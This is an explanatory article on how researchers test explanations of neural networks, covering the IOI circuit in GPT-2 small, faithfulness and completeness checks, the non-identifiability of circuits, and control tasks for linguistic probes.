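# Control tasks, adversarial reruns and held-out tests for explanations of neural networks

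## What does an explanation of a trained network claim?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a stretch of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, through long chains of multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. A training procedure sets them by starting from random values and adjusting them over many examples until the network gives the right outputs. The people who design that procedure need not know what the finished weights do. Interpretability is the attempt to find out, and its mechanistic branch studies the network's internal computation. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) count a network as understood when someone can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal.

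Several incompatible explanations of a trained network often fit the same evidence, so an explanation can look right and be wrong. Researchers have built checks to tell which explanations are true, but each check can establish more or less depending on exactly what the explanation claims.

### What is inside

Most current language models are transformers. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a small one that researchers still use as a test case. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token. Twelve layers update these lists in turn. Each layer holds 12 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the list at each token separately. A head gives a weight to the current token and to each earlier one, in effect a degree of attention, and copies information over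 in proportion. Both kinds of component add their results to the running list, so that after layer $\ell$ the list is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell .$$

The network uses the last list to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the network's top prediction for the next token.

Activations are the numbers that a part of the network produces while processing an input. They change with each input, while the weights stay fixed. Anyone with the weights can print every activation, overwrite any of them partway through the computation and see how the output changes, which is more access than neuroscientists have to a brain. But the activations aren't labeled, and the obvious parts of the network make poor units of meaning. Sharkey and colleagues point out that single neurons and attention heads often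 respond to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder, one response to this problem, is a second network trained to rewrite the activations $h$ as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, so that $h \approx Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the features and nearly all the entries of $z$ are zero. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of $z$. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is active and give it a name, such as "words of praise", as a hypothesis about what it represents. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, class sparse autoencoders as correlational because finding a feature does not by itself show that anything later in the network depends on it.

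### Four claims of rising strength

Explanations of a network make claims of at least four strengths:

1. A property can be read from the activations.
2. The network uses that property to produce its output.
3. These parts are enough to produce the behaviour.
4. This is the algorithm that the parts carry out.

Researchers usually test whether a property is readable by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations. The simplest probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the vector of activations and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. Researchers fit $W$ and $b$ on labelled examples, such as words marked as nouns or verbs. High accuracy on new examples means that the activations carry enough information for this classifier to recover the label.

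Use is a causal matter, and testing it means interfering with the network. The standard tool is ablation, which replaces a component's activation with zero, with an average, or with its value on a different input (this last version is resample ablation). For a set of components $S$, an input $x$ and some score $M$ of the network's output $f(x)$, the effect is

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]})\big),$$

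where $\tilde h$ is the replacement. A large effect means that the output depended on what $S$ was carrying.

A network can be described as a graph of components and connections, and a circuit is a subset of that graph said to produce a given behaviour. To test whether the circuit is sufficient, the researcher ablates everything else. Faithfulness measures how closely an explanation, here the circuit run alone, reproduces what the full network does. Scores are rarely perfect. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say the typical circuit accounts for 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

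A claim about the algorithm goes further still, because it says what each part computes and what its output stands for. Mueller and colleagues equate an algorithm in this sense with a complete causal graph that explains how the network will generalise. Behaviour alone is weak evidence of which algorithm a network uses. A person adds numbers by carrying digits, but a small transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock) learned a method built from Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. One direct test is the interchange intervention, in which researchers set part of the network to the value it takes on another input and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

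Evidence for one of these claims does not carry over to the next. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) shows this most clearly for the first step. It reports controlled tests on synthetic tasks that the experimenters knew did not require a certain property. Probes still recovered the property from the network's representations with high accuracy, so their success was not evidence that the network relied on it. Such cases are easy to imagine because the running list is additive, and something an early layer wrote can still be in the list at layer 10 even if no later component reads it. Elazar and colleagues (2021) deleted properties from the activations and measured the damage. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they concluded that a probe's accuracy does not correlate with the property's importance to the task.

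The distinction matters most on inputs that nobody has tried. Mueller and colleagues ask whether a model refused a request because of a concept of toxicity or only because of a surface feature that tends to accompany toxic text, such as the mention of a demographic group. A probe for toxicity might score well in both cases, but the refusals would be likely to generalise safely only if the concept caused them. The sentence "This head detects toxicity" could express any of the four claims, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) traces some failures in deployment to evidence that addresses a different question from the one the claim implies.

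### A worked example: the IOI circuit

The best-known attempt to make all four claims together concerns one small grammatical skill, indirect object identification (IOI). The network has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and looked for the attention heads in GPT-2 small that perform the task.

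Their main score is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. This measure is lenient because it ignores every other word the network might have produced. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which studies the same task, reports that the model's accuracy is 79.7%.

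A three-step algorithm solves the task: find the names in the sentence, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the network's 144 heads implement this algorithm. To find them, they worked backwards from the output. For each head, they reran the network, replacing the head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how much the logit difference changed. This identified the heads that act directly on the output, and they then used the same method to find the heads that act on those. The 26 heads fall into seven classes.

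| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Produce the same signal by another route, through the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (S is the subject) |
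| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Push against the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name mainly when the name movers are missing |

Some of the evidence is about what a head does, not just whether it matters. To test whether name movers copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed names through each head's weights and checked whether the same name was among the top five predictions. It was over 95% of the time for the three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

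The work on the S-inhibition heads is more searching, and closer to what a claim about an algorithm needs. These heads might be passing on which name to avoid, or which position to avoid. The team took the heads' outputs from altered sentences, in which they had reversed or scrambled one of the two signals, and inserted them into the original run. The logit difference came out at roughly

$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}},$$

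where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. The mean error was 7% of the normal score. With both signals reversed the network preferred "John", by 3.16. Position therefore counts for more than the name itself, a detail that the three-step summary leaves out.

Under this account, the network relies on detecting the repeated name, so a sentence that repeats both names should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a remark about Mary having a good day, the network favored the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added remark mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. They concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit. They also saw the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary", which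 their analysis did not cover.

All of this concerns attention heads. The team left the MLPs running throughout, and knocking out every MLP after the first destroys the network's ability to do the task. So the claim that "these 26 heads suffice" means they suffice together with everything in the network that is not a head.

### Faithfulness, completeness, minimality

Wang and colleagues ran the circuit alone by replacing the activation of each head outside it with that head's average over sentences that have the same template but three unrelated names. Setting the activations to zero would have been arbitrary, since later components may depend on the average level of their inputs. The average keeps what is constant across the sentences, such as the fact that a name belongs in this position, and removes what varies, such as which name it is. $F(C)$ denotes the average logit difference of a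 circuit $C$ run in this way, and $F(M)$ denotes that of the full model.

Faithfulness asks that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovers 87% of the full score.

The backup heads show why this is not enough. When the team knocked out all three name movers, expecting the behaviour to collapse, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads that had contributed little began copying the name instead. The team guesses that dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, had made the network robust to losing components. Whatever the cause, a small effect from an ablation does not prove that a component was idle.

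Their toy case makes the problem sharper. Imagine a model that contains two identical circuits and succeeds if either one does. An explanation that names only one of them is perfectly faithful and leaves out half of the mechanism. The omission shows up on removing the named circuit from both sides: the explanation now has nothing left, while the model still works. Completeness turns this into a requirement. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

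$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, so that circuit and model stay alike under the same damage.

The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so the team tried a sample. Random subsets gave small gaps, and so did removing whole classes of heads. The team then built subsets greedily, choosing one component at a time to make the gap as large as possible, and reached a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. These subsets mixed heads from several classes and had no evident meaning.

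The minimality test checks that the circuit contains no unnecessary heads. For every head $v$ in the circuit, there should be some subset $K$ such that removing $v$ after removing $K$ substantially changes $F$. All 26 heads passed, but the threshold was low. The head with the smallest effect changed the score by about 1% of its original value.

A smaller circuit of 13 heads, which omits the backup and negative name movers, had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Judged by faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit would be the better explanation, even though it leaves out half of the 26 heads, including all eight backups. Random and class-by-class removals quickly show that it is incomplete, but under the greedy search both circuits fail about equally badly. The published circuit is therefore still credible as a list of heads that matter, with fair evidence for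 what several of them do. As a complete account of how GPT-2 small performs the task, however, it failed its authors' own hardest test, as they acknowledge, and other researchers have since tested it further.

Each of the main checks targets a different mistake. A control task keeps a probe's inputs and outputs but makes the labels random, to catch cases where the probe has memorised its answers but the researcher credits the network with the knowledge. Running the same analysis on a null network, which has the same architecture but randomised weights, should expose findings that do not depend on training. Resample ablation of the parts that an explanation calls irrelevant tests whether it has wrongly left any out. Adversarial reruns look for explanations that hold on average but fail under particular inputs or combinations of removals. Held-out tests check for overfitting, where an explanation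 describes only the cases used to build it. Networks whose algorithm is known in advance show whether a wrong explanation can pass the other checks. In a blind audit, the investigators do not know what was planted in the network, so they cannot find it only because they knew it was there.

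## Why do several incompatible explanations fit the same network?

Wang and colleagues could not determine from faithfulness alone which of their two IOI circuits was the right account, because the explanation was not identifiable. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable when the available observations determine its value uniquely. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable when exactly one explanation fits the evidence and meets the criteria in use.

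*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper named after a brain scan that seemed to find emotion in a dead fish, gives this a formal definition. Researchers first choose which questions $q$ about the network an explanation should answer, and how much weight each one gets (a distribution $\mu$). They also choose a class $\mathcal{E}$ of admissible explanations, such as all linear probes or all circuits, and a measure $D$ of how wrong an answer is. If $q(N)$ is the network's true answer and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that follows from explanation $e$, the error of $e$ is

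$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(N),\, S_e(q)\big)\big].$$

The task is identifiable if only one $e$ in $\mathcal{E}$ has the lowest error, not counting differences that everyone has agreed to ignore, such as a rotation of the coordinates.

This problem is separate from noise. Testing on ten times as many inputs gives a more precise estimate of each explanation's error, but no amount of data will distinguish two explanations whose errors are exactly the same.

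### Underspecification and overdetermination

One of the two ways identifiability can fail is underspecification, which means that many models fit the same observations. For example, the function XOR is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute it as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These procedures give the same output for all four possible inputs, so we can't tell from the network's outputs which of them it uses, if it uses either.

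In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two small networks and proved that their outputs have identical statistics after two steps, even though the input reaches the output through every other unit in one network and along a single chain in the other. No number of experiments that set only the input and read only the output can therefore tell them apart. Recording one interior unit as well distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

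Several incompatible explanations can still fit when we examine a network's internal activations. A flexible probe can reach the same accuracy on labelled activations in many different ways, and the labels don't show which of these would stay accurate on new data.

Overdetermination means that the network contains several pathways that can each produce the behaviour alone. The IOI circuit comes close to this, because its backup heads take over when the name movers are removed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* associates underspecification mainly with predictive methods such as probes and sparse autoencoders, and overdetermination mainly with causal ones such as ablation and circuit discovery.

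Underspecification and overdetermination need different remedies. In underspecification, the class of explanations is so flexible that many of its members fit without corresponding to anything in the network. Limiting a probe's capacity or penalising complexity removes some of these. In overdetermination, the network really does contain the redundant pathways. A rule that favours small explanations will arbitrarily keep one pathway and discard another, so the researcher needs richer interventions that show how the pathways combine.

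### Two pathways that each suffice

The same paper works through a minimal example. The input $X$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Two internal nodes copy it, so $A = X$ and $B = X$. The output is $Y = A \lor B$, which is 1 if at least one of the nodes is 1. The network therefore computes $Y = X$, and either node alone would be enough to do so.

There are four candidate circuits: $\varnothing$, $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A,B\}$. Running a circuit alone means setting every node outside it to 0. For $\{A\}$ this sets $B$ to 0, which leaves $Y = A = X$, the correct output. The same goes for $\{B\}$, while for $\{A,B\}$ there is nothing to ablate. The empty circuit always outputs 0, which is wrong whenever $X = 1$. Counting the share of inputs on which circuit and network disagree,

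$$L(\{A\}) = L(\{B\}) = L(\{A,B\}) = 0, \qquad L(\varnothing) = p.$$

The circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A,B\}$ are all perfectly faithful. Choosing the smallest eliminates $\{A,B\}$ but leaves $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ tied. No further principled preference can break the tie, because swapping the names $A$ and $B$ leaves the network unchanged, so any standard that ignores the names must rate the two circuits equally. Minimality also has a drawback here, since it eliminates the only circuit that includes both pathways.

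The researcher can now set $A$ or $B$ by hand. If the node belongs to the circuit, we compute the circuit's prediction with the node set to the same value. Otherwise, the prediction stays the same, because the circuit holds that node at 0.

| Intervention | Network outputs | $\{A\}$ predicts | $\{B\}$ predicts | $\{A,B\}$ predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $X$ | $X$ | $X$ | $X$ |
| Set $A$ to 1 | 1 | 1 | $X$ | 1 |
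| Set $A$ to 0 | $X$ | 0 | $X$ | $X$ |
| Set $B$ to 1 | 1 | $X$ | 1 | 1 |
| Set $B$ to 0 | $X$ | $X$ | 0 | $X$ |

The circuit $\{A\}$ now fails in two rows. With $B$ set to 1 it predicts $X$ where the network outputs 1, an error whenever $X = 0$. With $A$ set to 0 it predicts 0, but the network still receives $X$ through $B$, so this is an error whenever $X = 1$. Its total error is

$$L(\{A\}) = \mu(B{:=}1)\,(1-p) + \mu(A{:=}0)\,p,$$

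where $\mu(\cdot)$ is the weight given to that intervention. If all five rows count equally and $p = \tfrac12$, the error is 0.2. By symmetry $\{B\}$ does just as badly, and $\{A,B\}$ is the only circuit left with zero error.

The third and fifth rows also show why ablating one node at a time is misleading here, as it was with the backup heads. Setting either node to 0 in the full network changes nothing, although the two together carry everything the output depends on. The completeness test from the IOI study would reveal the mistake.

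Interventions also help identify the algorithm. On ordinary inputs $A$ and $B$ are always equal, so "A or B" and "A and B" give the same output. If the researcher sets $A$ to 0 while $X$ is 1, $B$ is still 1, so "A or B" gives 1 and "A and B" gives 0.

If at least one admissible explanation is exactly right, adding questions can only shrink the set of explanations that answer all of them correctly, so asking fewer questions cannot make an explanation unique. Admitting fewer candidate explanations can, but the uniqueness is then partly an assumption.

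The toy case is easy because its designers knew where to intervene. In a large network, redundant pathways may be active only in some contexts, and finding the interventions that separate them is an open problem. A poor choice of intervention can make a wrong explanation look well supported. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, and the result held on new questions. However, the neurons' activations were nearly constant from one question to the next, and giving them the values they take on other capital questions barely changed the margin. There was therefore no evidence that they held anything specific to one answer, such as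 Paris, although the zeroing test alone could have suggested that they did.

The blog post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* describes a toy network in which additional tests narrowed down the candidate circuits but didn't single one out. The experiment transplanted activations between a normal input and a corrupted one. Several circuits scored perfectly on tests of whether their own activations could restore or destroy the behaviour. The experiment also applied these tests to the rest of the network, and only one set of nodes left a remainder that was irrelevant to the behaviour. But those nodes could be linked by different subsets of the connections, and all the top variants had the same scores.

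### What enumeration finds

Most networks have too many possible explanations to test them all, so nobody can say how many would fit. Méloux and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training networks on XOR and other Boolean functions that were small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They examined two approaches. A researcher can find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret it, or start with an algorithm and look for a part of the network that might implement it.

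Neither route led to a single explanation. For the first, Yavuz's summary says that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour and that one circuit could be interpreted in several ways. For the second, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that multiple alignments between algorithm and network met the field's criteria at the same time. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, many incompatible circuits remained even after selecting for faithfulness and minimality, and the enumeration also found incompatible explanations for random networks.

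Suppose a hidden unit in an XOR network is strongly active unless both inputs are 0. The unit computes "at least one" if high activation stands for "true", but it computes "neither" if low activation does, and the units that read from it then need new labels to match. The activations alone don't determine which reading is right. This ambiguity is fairly harmless, because each reading translates into the other. A more serious one arises if the network has spare units. Some of them might track "at least one" and "both" while others track "only the first" and "only the second", in which case both procedures for computing XOR can be mapped onto the network.

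That suggests wider networks should have more ties, and *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 follow-up, found that they do. It also trained small multi-layer perceptrons on Boolean tasks, varying the architecture and the training. Larger hidden layers significantly increased the number of equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity correlated only weakly with uniqueness, while task complexity was a strong predictor. On simpler tasks the networks collapsed to one causal pathway but had increasingly redundant circuits, so the analysis can find several circuits even when the network has a single pathway.

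Language models are too large to enumerate fully, but researchers can enumerate part of one. In a second study, Yavuz used questions that a model answers in two steps. For example, to answer one question with Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*, the model first has to identify Simba, the main character. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and gave them the activations they have when the model is asked only for the intermediate answer, such as Simba. In three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer on 28 of the 32 questions, while changing 12 random neurons never did.

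Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons and found that the whole group was rarely necessary. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. The claim that the 12 neurons produce the shift is true in those cases, but the same claim is true of each of the two smaller subsets.

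Such separate subsets were more common when the model was unsure. They appeared in 13 of the 15 cases with a low initial margin for the right answer, compared with 4 of the 13 cases with a high margin. Yavuz rightly calls this finding exploratory, since he chose the cut-off between low and high margins after seeing the results for one of the models. The counts also cover only neurons already picked for their large effects, so they would not include alternatives elsewhere in the network.

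### Different circuits, same computation

The differences between two circuits can be unimportant. Makou and colleagues studied this with a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to produce D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They used ACDC, an algorithm that removes the connections with the least effect on the output, to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

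Makou and colleagues found different circuits for rare and common tokens, and those for rare tokens were systematically larger. But other results suggest that the models don't use a separate mechanism for rare tokens. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped on common ones, and vice versa. A core shared by the circuits for most frequency bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest. The computation also still worked after internal activations were swapped between rare and common inputs. They call the effect phantom specialization and attribute it to the pruning algorithm, which has to select among redundant connections, so small differences in the input can change which ones it keeps.

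They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained six small transformers to follow either of two rules, depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components. Using the same procedure, they then found that the circuits differed in function as well as structure. This gives some reason to trust the negative result on the copying task, although that result doesn't cover differences between token positions or between features within one component.

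An easier scoring method would have hidden these results. Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of its components, including connections that the algorithm had removed. In this study, this method inflated the circuits' accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two subgraphs of a language model that both achieve perfect accuracy on the IOI task but overlap by only 4.1%. It also describes a subgraph of just three connections, none of which is individually indispensable. These results cast doubt on the idea that one could report the core shared by several circuits and treat the rest as noise. Makou and colleagues may have found a shared core because they reran one algorithm under slightly different conditions, whereas *All Circuits Lead to Rome* presents a way to find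 circuits that work well and share little. If so, agreement between repeated runs partly reflects the search method, and a core that appears every time may still be replaceable.

Some of these explanations differ because they describe the network at different levels. A chess program can be described as searching for good moves or as shuffling bits, and both descriptions are correct. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that this kind of non-identifiability is worth accepting. The paper defines interpretations relative to a fixed set of variables, so one circuit can have a different interpretation at each level. It also shows that if two networks counted as equivalent whenever their interpretations matched at some level, equivalence would mean only that they compute the same function, and the comparison would give no information about mechanism.

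### Does one true explanation have to exist?

A realist about mechanisms thinks that a trained network runs a particular algorithm and that interpretability should discover it. Kästner and Crook (2024) argue along these lines in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. They say that training gives a network's components specialised roles that nobody programmed, and that researchers can uncover this organisation the way biologists uncover an organism's.

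Kästner and Crook's main example is a group of curve detectors that Chris Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1, an image classifier. A rival explanation was that these neurons recognised a limited set of curved objects. Olah's team found that the neurons responded to synthetic curves regardless of fill or colour. The team then set the weights of a blank network by hand to implement a curve-detecting algorithm, and its responses closely matched the original's. Kästner and Crook regard this reconstruction as a severe test, one that the curve-detection hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false.

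How severe a test the reconstruction was depends on the rival explanations. It shows that the proposed algorithm is enough to produce the original network's responses, but any other algorithm that produces the same responses would have passed too. Olah's team had better evidence against such a rival because they had also traced the original network's weights back to its input layer and built their version with the same structure.

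*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that realists can keep their view, but that they have more reason than anyone to care about identifiability, because they want to find the true algorithm and need evidence that singles it out.

Realists can point to He and colleagues for a sign that evidence about mechanism can be decisive. They consider a claim about a network together with every mechanism that would make the claim false. $D^*$ is the amount of information per trial that separates the real mechanism from the nearest of these, under the best available experiment. If $D^* = 0$, the data look the same whether the claim is true or false, and no amount of data can establish it. If $D^* > 0$, researchers can establish the claim with an error probability of at most $\alpha$, and on average they need at least

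$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. For a 5% error rate, the numerator is about 3.

He and colleagues compared the mechanisms of networks that behave alike. They trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a binary sequence contained an odd number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. For each network, they looked for the smallest set of units on which interchange interventions changed the output as predicted more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. On the IOI task, GPT-2 small needed three heads, while five models with the same architecture, trained from different random seeds, needed two. In each of those five, exactly one pair of the 144 heads passed the test, so the smallest set is sometimes unique in a real language model.

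That uniqueness depends on the criterion, though. When He and colleagues raised the threshold to 95%, some of the five models needed three heads and others still needed two. They also certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in seven larger language models, but the typical claim is only that some set of at most $k$ components carries the answer. Such a claim can be true of several sets at once, and it doesn't specify what the components compute.

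Pragmatists prefer to judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict and control the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this view and holds that no single explanation is correct for every purpose. It accepts that nothing prevents researchers from choosing a purpose that favours a theory they already prefer. It argues that once they have fixed the questions, the admissible explanations and the scoring, which explanation does best is an objective fact about the network. Researchers should therefore make these choices public, so that readers can recognise a convenient restriction as an assumption.

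The realist can still fairly reply that two explanations that predict equally well on every input tried so far can disagree about the next one. Someone using an explanation to predict a model's behavior in a new situation needs the one that will keep working, and past usefulness doesn't show which that is. A pragmatist can answer by adding new situations to the questions, but only those that somebody has thought of.

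Other researchers appeal to simplicity and the other virtues that scientists use to choose between theories that fit the same data. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi (2025) have developed such criteria for mechanistic interpretability. Science could hardly do without these preferences, and they are the right kind of remedy for underspecification. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* partly adopts them, as limits on which explanations are admissible or as prior weights on them, but objects that they often fail to single out one explanation, as with $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$. Redundancy makes this worse, because the simplest faithful circuit may be simple only because it omits a pathway. Defenders of the virtues can reply that simplicity was never supposed to work alone, and that an account which predicts the effects of more interventions is better by their own criteria. That seems right, but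 the choice between explanations then depends mostly on the interventions.

The paper proposes that when the evidence doesn't single out one explanation, researchers should report all the explanations that remain consistent with it, or a confidence set when the data are limited. For the two-pathway network, before anyone intervenes on $A$ or $B$, they should report that either pathway suffices and the data don't favour one. A realist can treat the set as a list of candidates for the true explanation, and a pragmatist can ask whether the explanations differ in any way that matters for the purpose they serve.

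A report of all the surviving explanations is most useful when they have something in common. In nine of the 13 high-margin cases in Yavuz's data, any two subsets of neurons that could each change the answer shared at least one neuron. That finding doesn't depend on which subset a researcher prefers. When the explanations barely overlap, the report is much less useful, except as a warning. Finding every surviving explanation may also be impossible. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about $2 \times 10^{43}$, so in practice researchers can report only the survivors that their search reached.

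## What does a control task show about a probe?

A flexible probe can fit its labels by learning the task from scratch. If a network's activations preserve everything about the input sentence, a large enough probe with enough labelled examples can learn from them anything it could have learned from the sentence itself, even if the network has not learned any grammar. John Hewitt's blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares this to training a classifier to recognise objects in a camera's pictures. The classifier's success doesn't show that the camera has learned to recognise objects.

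This mistake is easy to make with part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, because most English words nearly always have the same tag. A probe that can identify a word from the activations can memorise its tag during training. It will then do well on new sentences too, because most of the same words turn up again. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much a probe can memorise like this.

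### Random tags for whole words

The control task for part-of-speech tagging takes four steps:

1. List every distinct word in the corpus (a word type, as opposed to its individual occurrences).
2. For each word type, draw one tag at random, giving each tag the probability with which it occurs in the real data.
3. Label every occurrence of the word with that tag, whatever the context.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations with the new labels, and test it on new sentences.

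The network cannot have learned these tags, because they were drawn at random after it was trained. But a probe can learn them by memorising the tag for each word, since a word has the same tag wherever it appears. If every occurrence had its own random tag, no probe could predict the tags in new sentences better than chance, and the comparison would be useless.

Suppose a corpus has three sentences, with eight occurrences of five word types. Each occurrence is tagged D for determiner, N for noun or V for verb. Two occurrences are determiners, three are nouns and three are verbs, so the control task randomly assigns each word type D with probability 1/4, and N or V with probability 3/8 each. One possible draw assigns V to "the", D to "dogs", V to "run", N to "ends" and D to "bark".

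| Sentence | Real tags | Control tags |
|---|---|---|
| the dogs run | D N V | V D V |
| the run ends | D N V | V V N |
| dogs bark | N V | D D |

"Run" is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second, but its control tag is V in both.

Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

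If the activations carry only the identity of each word, the best possible probe is a list with one tag per word. It must mistag one "run", so it gets seven of the eight real tags right. It gets all eight control tags right, so its selectivity is 87.5 − 100 = −12.5 points. If the activations carry only the part of speech, a probe can get all eight real tags right. On the control task, though, it has to give one answer for all nouns, one for all verbs and one for all determiners. It gets at most five of the eight control tags right, for a selectivity of 100 − 62.5 = 37.5 points.

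Real activations carry both kinds of information. Control scores on them also have an upper limit, because a probe can only guess the control tag of a word that was not in its training data.

### The results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two recurrent layers, which process a sentence one word at a time. They used about 40,000 training sentences from the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated English corpus with 45 tags. These are their results for the first layer, in percent:

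| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real tags, but it also got 92.8% of the random tags right, so the extra 0.1 points could easily come from its own capacity. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right, so keeping a probe linear doesn't stop it from memorising.

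The control task measures what a probe can memorise, but the same probe may not have relied on memorisation when it learned the real tags. High accuracy with low selectivity could therefore come from memorisation or from information about the tags in ELMo's representations. So a selectivity of 4.5 does not mean that only 4.5 points of the accuracy come from ELMo.

Dropout was the most popular way to keep probes simple, but here it slightly reduced selectivity. This makes sense because dropout is meant to reduce the gap between training and test accuracy, and a memorised tag is still correct when the same word appears in a test sentence. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also helped, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of individual tags.

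There is some evidence that the larger probe drew distinctions of its own. Hewitt and Liang compared the errors of ten linear probes and ten with a hidden layer. The probes with a hidden layer were better at telling nouns from adjectives, but they often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suggested that a hidden layer lets the probe combine separate signs of "plural" and "name" that ELMo may never have combined, but they did not test this directly in that study.

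The trade-off is harder for dependency edges, where the probe has to find the word on which each word grammatically depends. For the control task, each word type gets one of three random rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words using a single matrix, reached 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, for a selectivity of 6.6. With one hidden layer the figures were 92.3%, 93.0% and −0.7, and with two they were 93.9%, 92.0% and 1.9. (The paper's prose gives 16.7 for the bilinear probe and 1.3 for the two-layer one, but its table shows that those are the results with dropout.)

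When the task is to find a word's grammatical parent, hidden layers add three to five points to the probe's accuracy on the real task, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure. These selectivities aren't comparable with those for part-of-speech tagging, because memorising three fixed rules is different from memorising 45 tags, and finding a word's parent is harder than tagging it.

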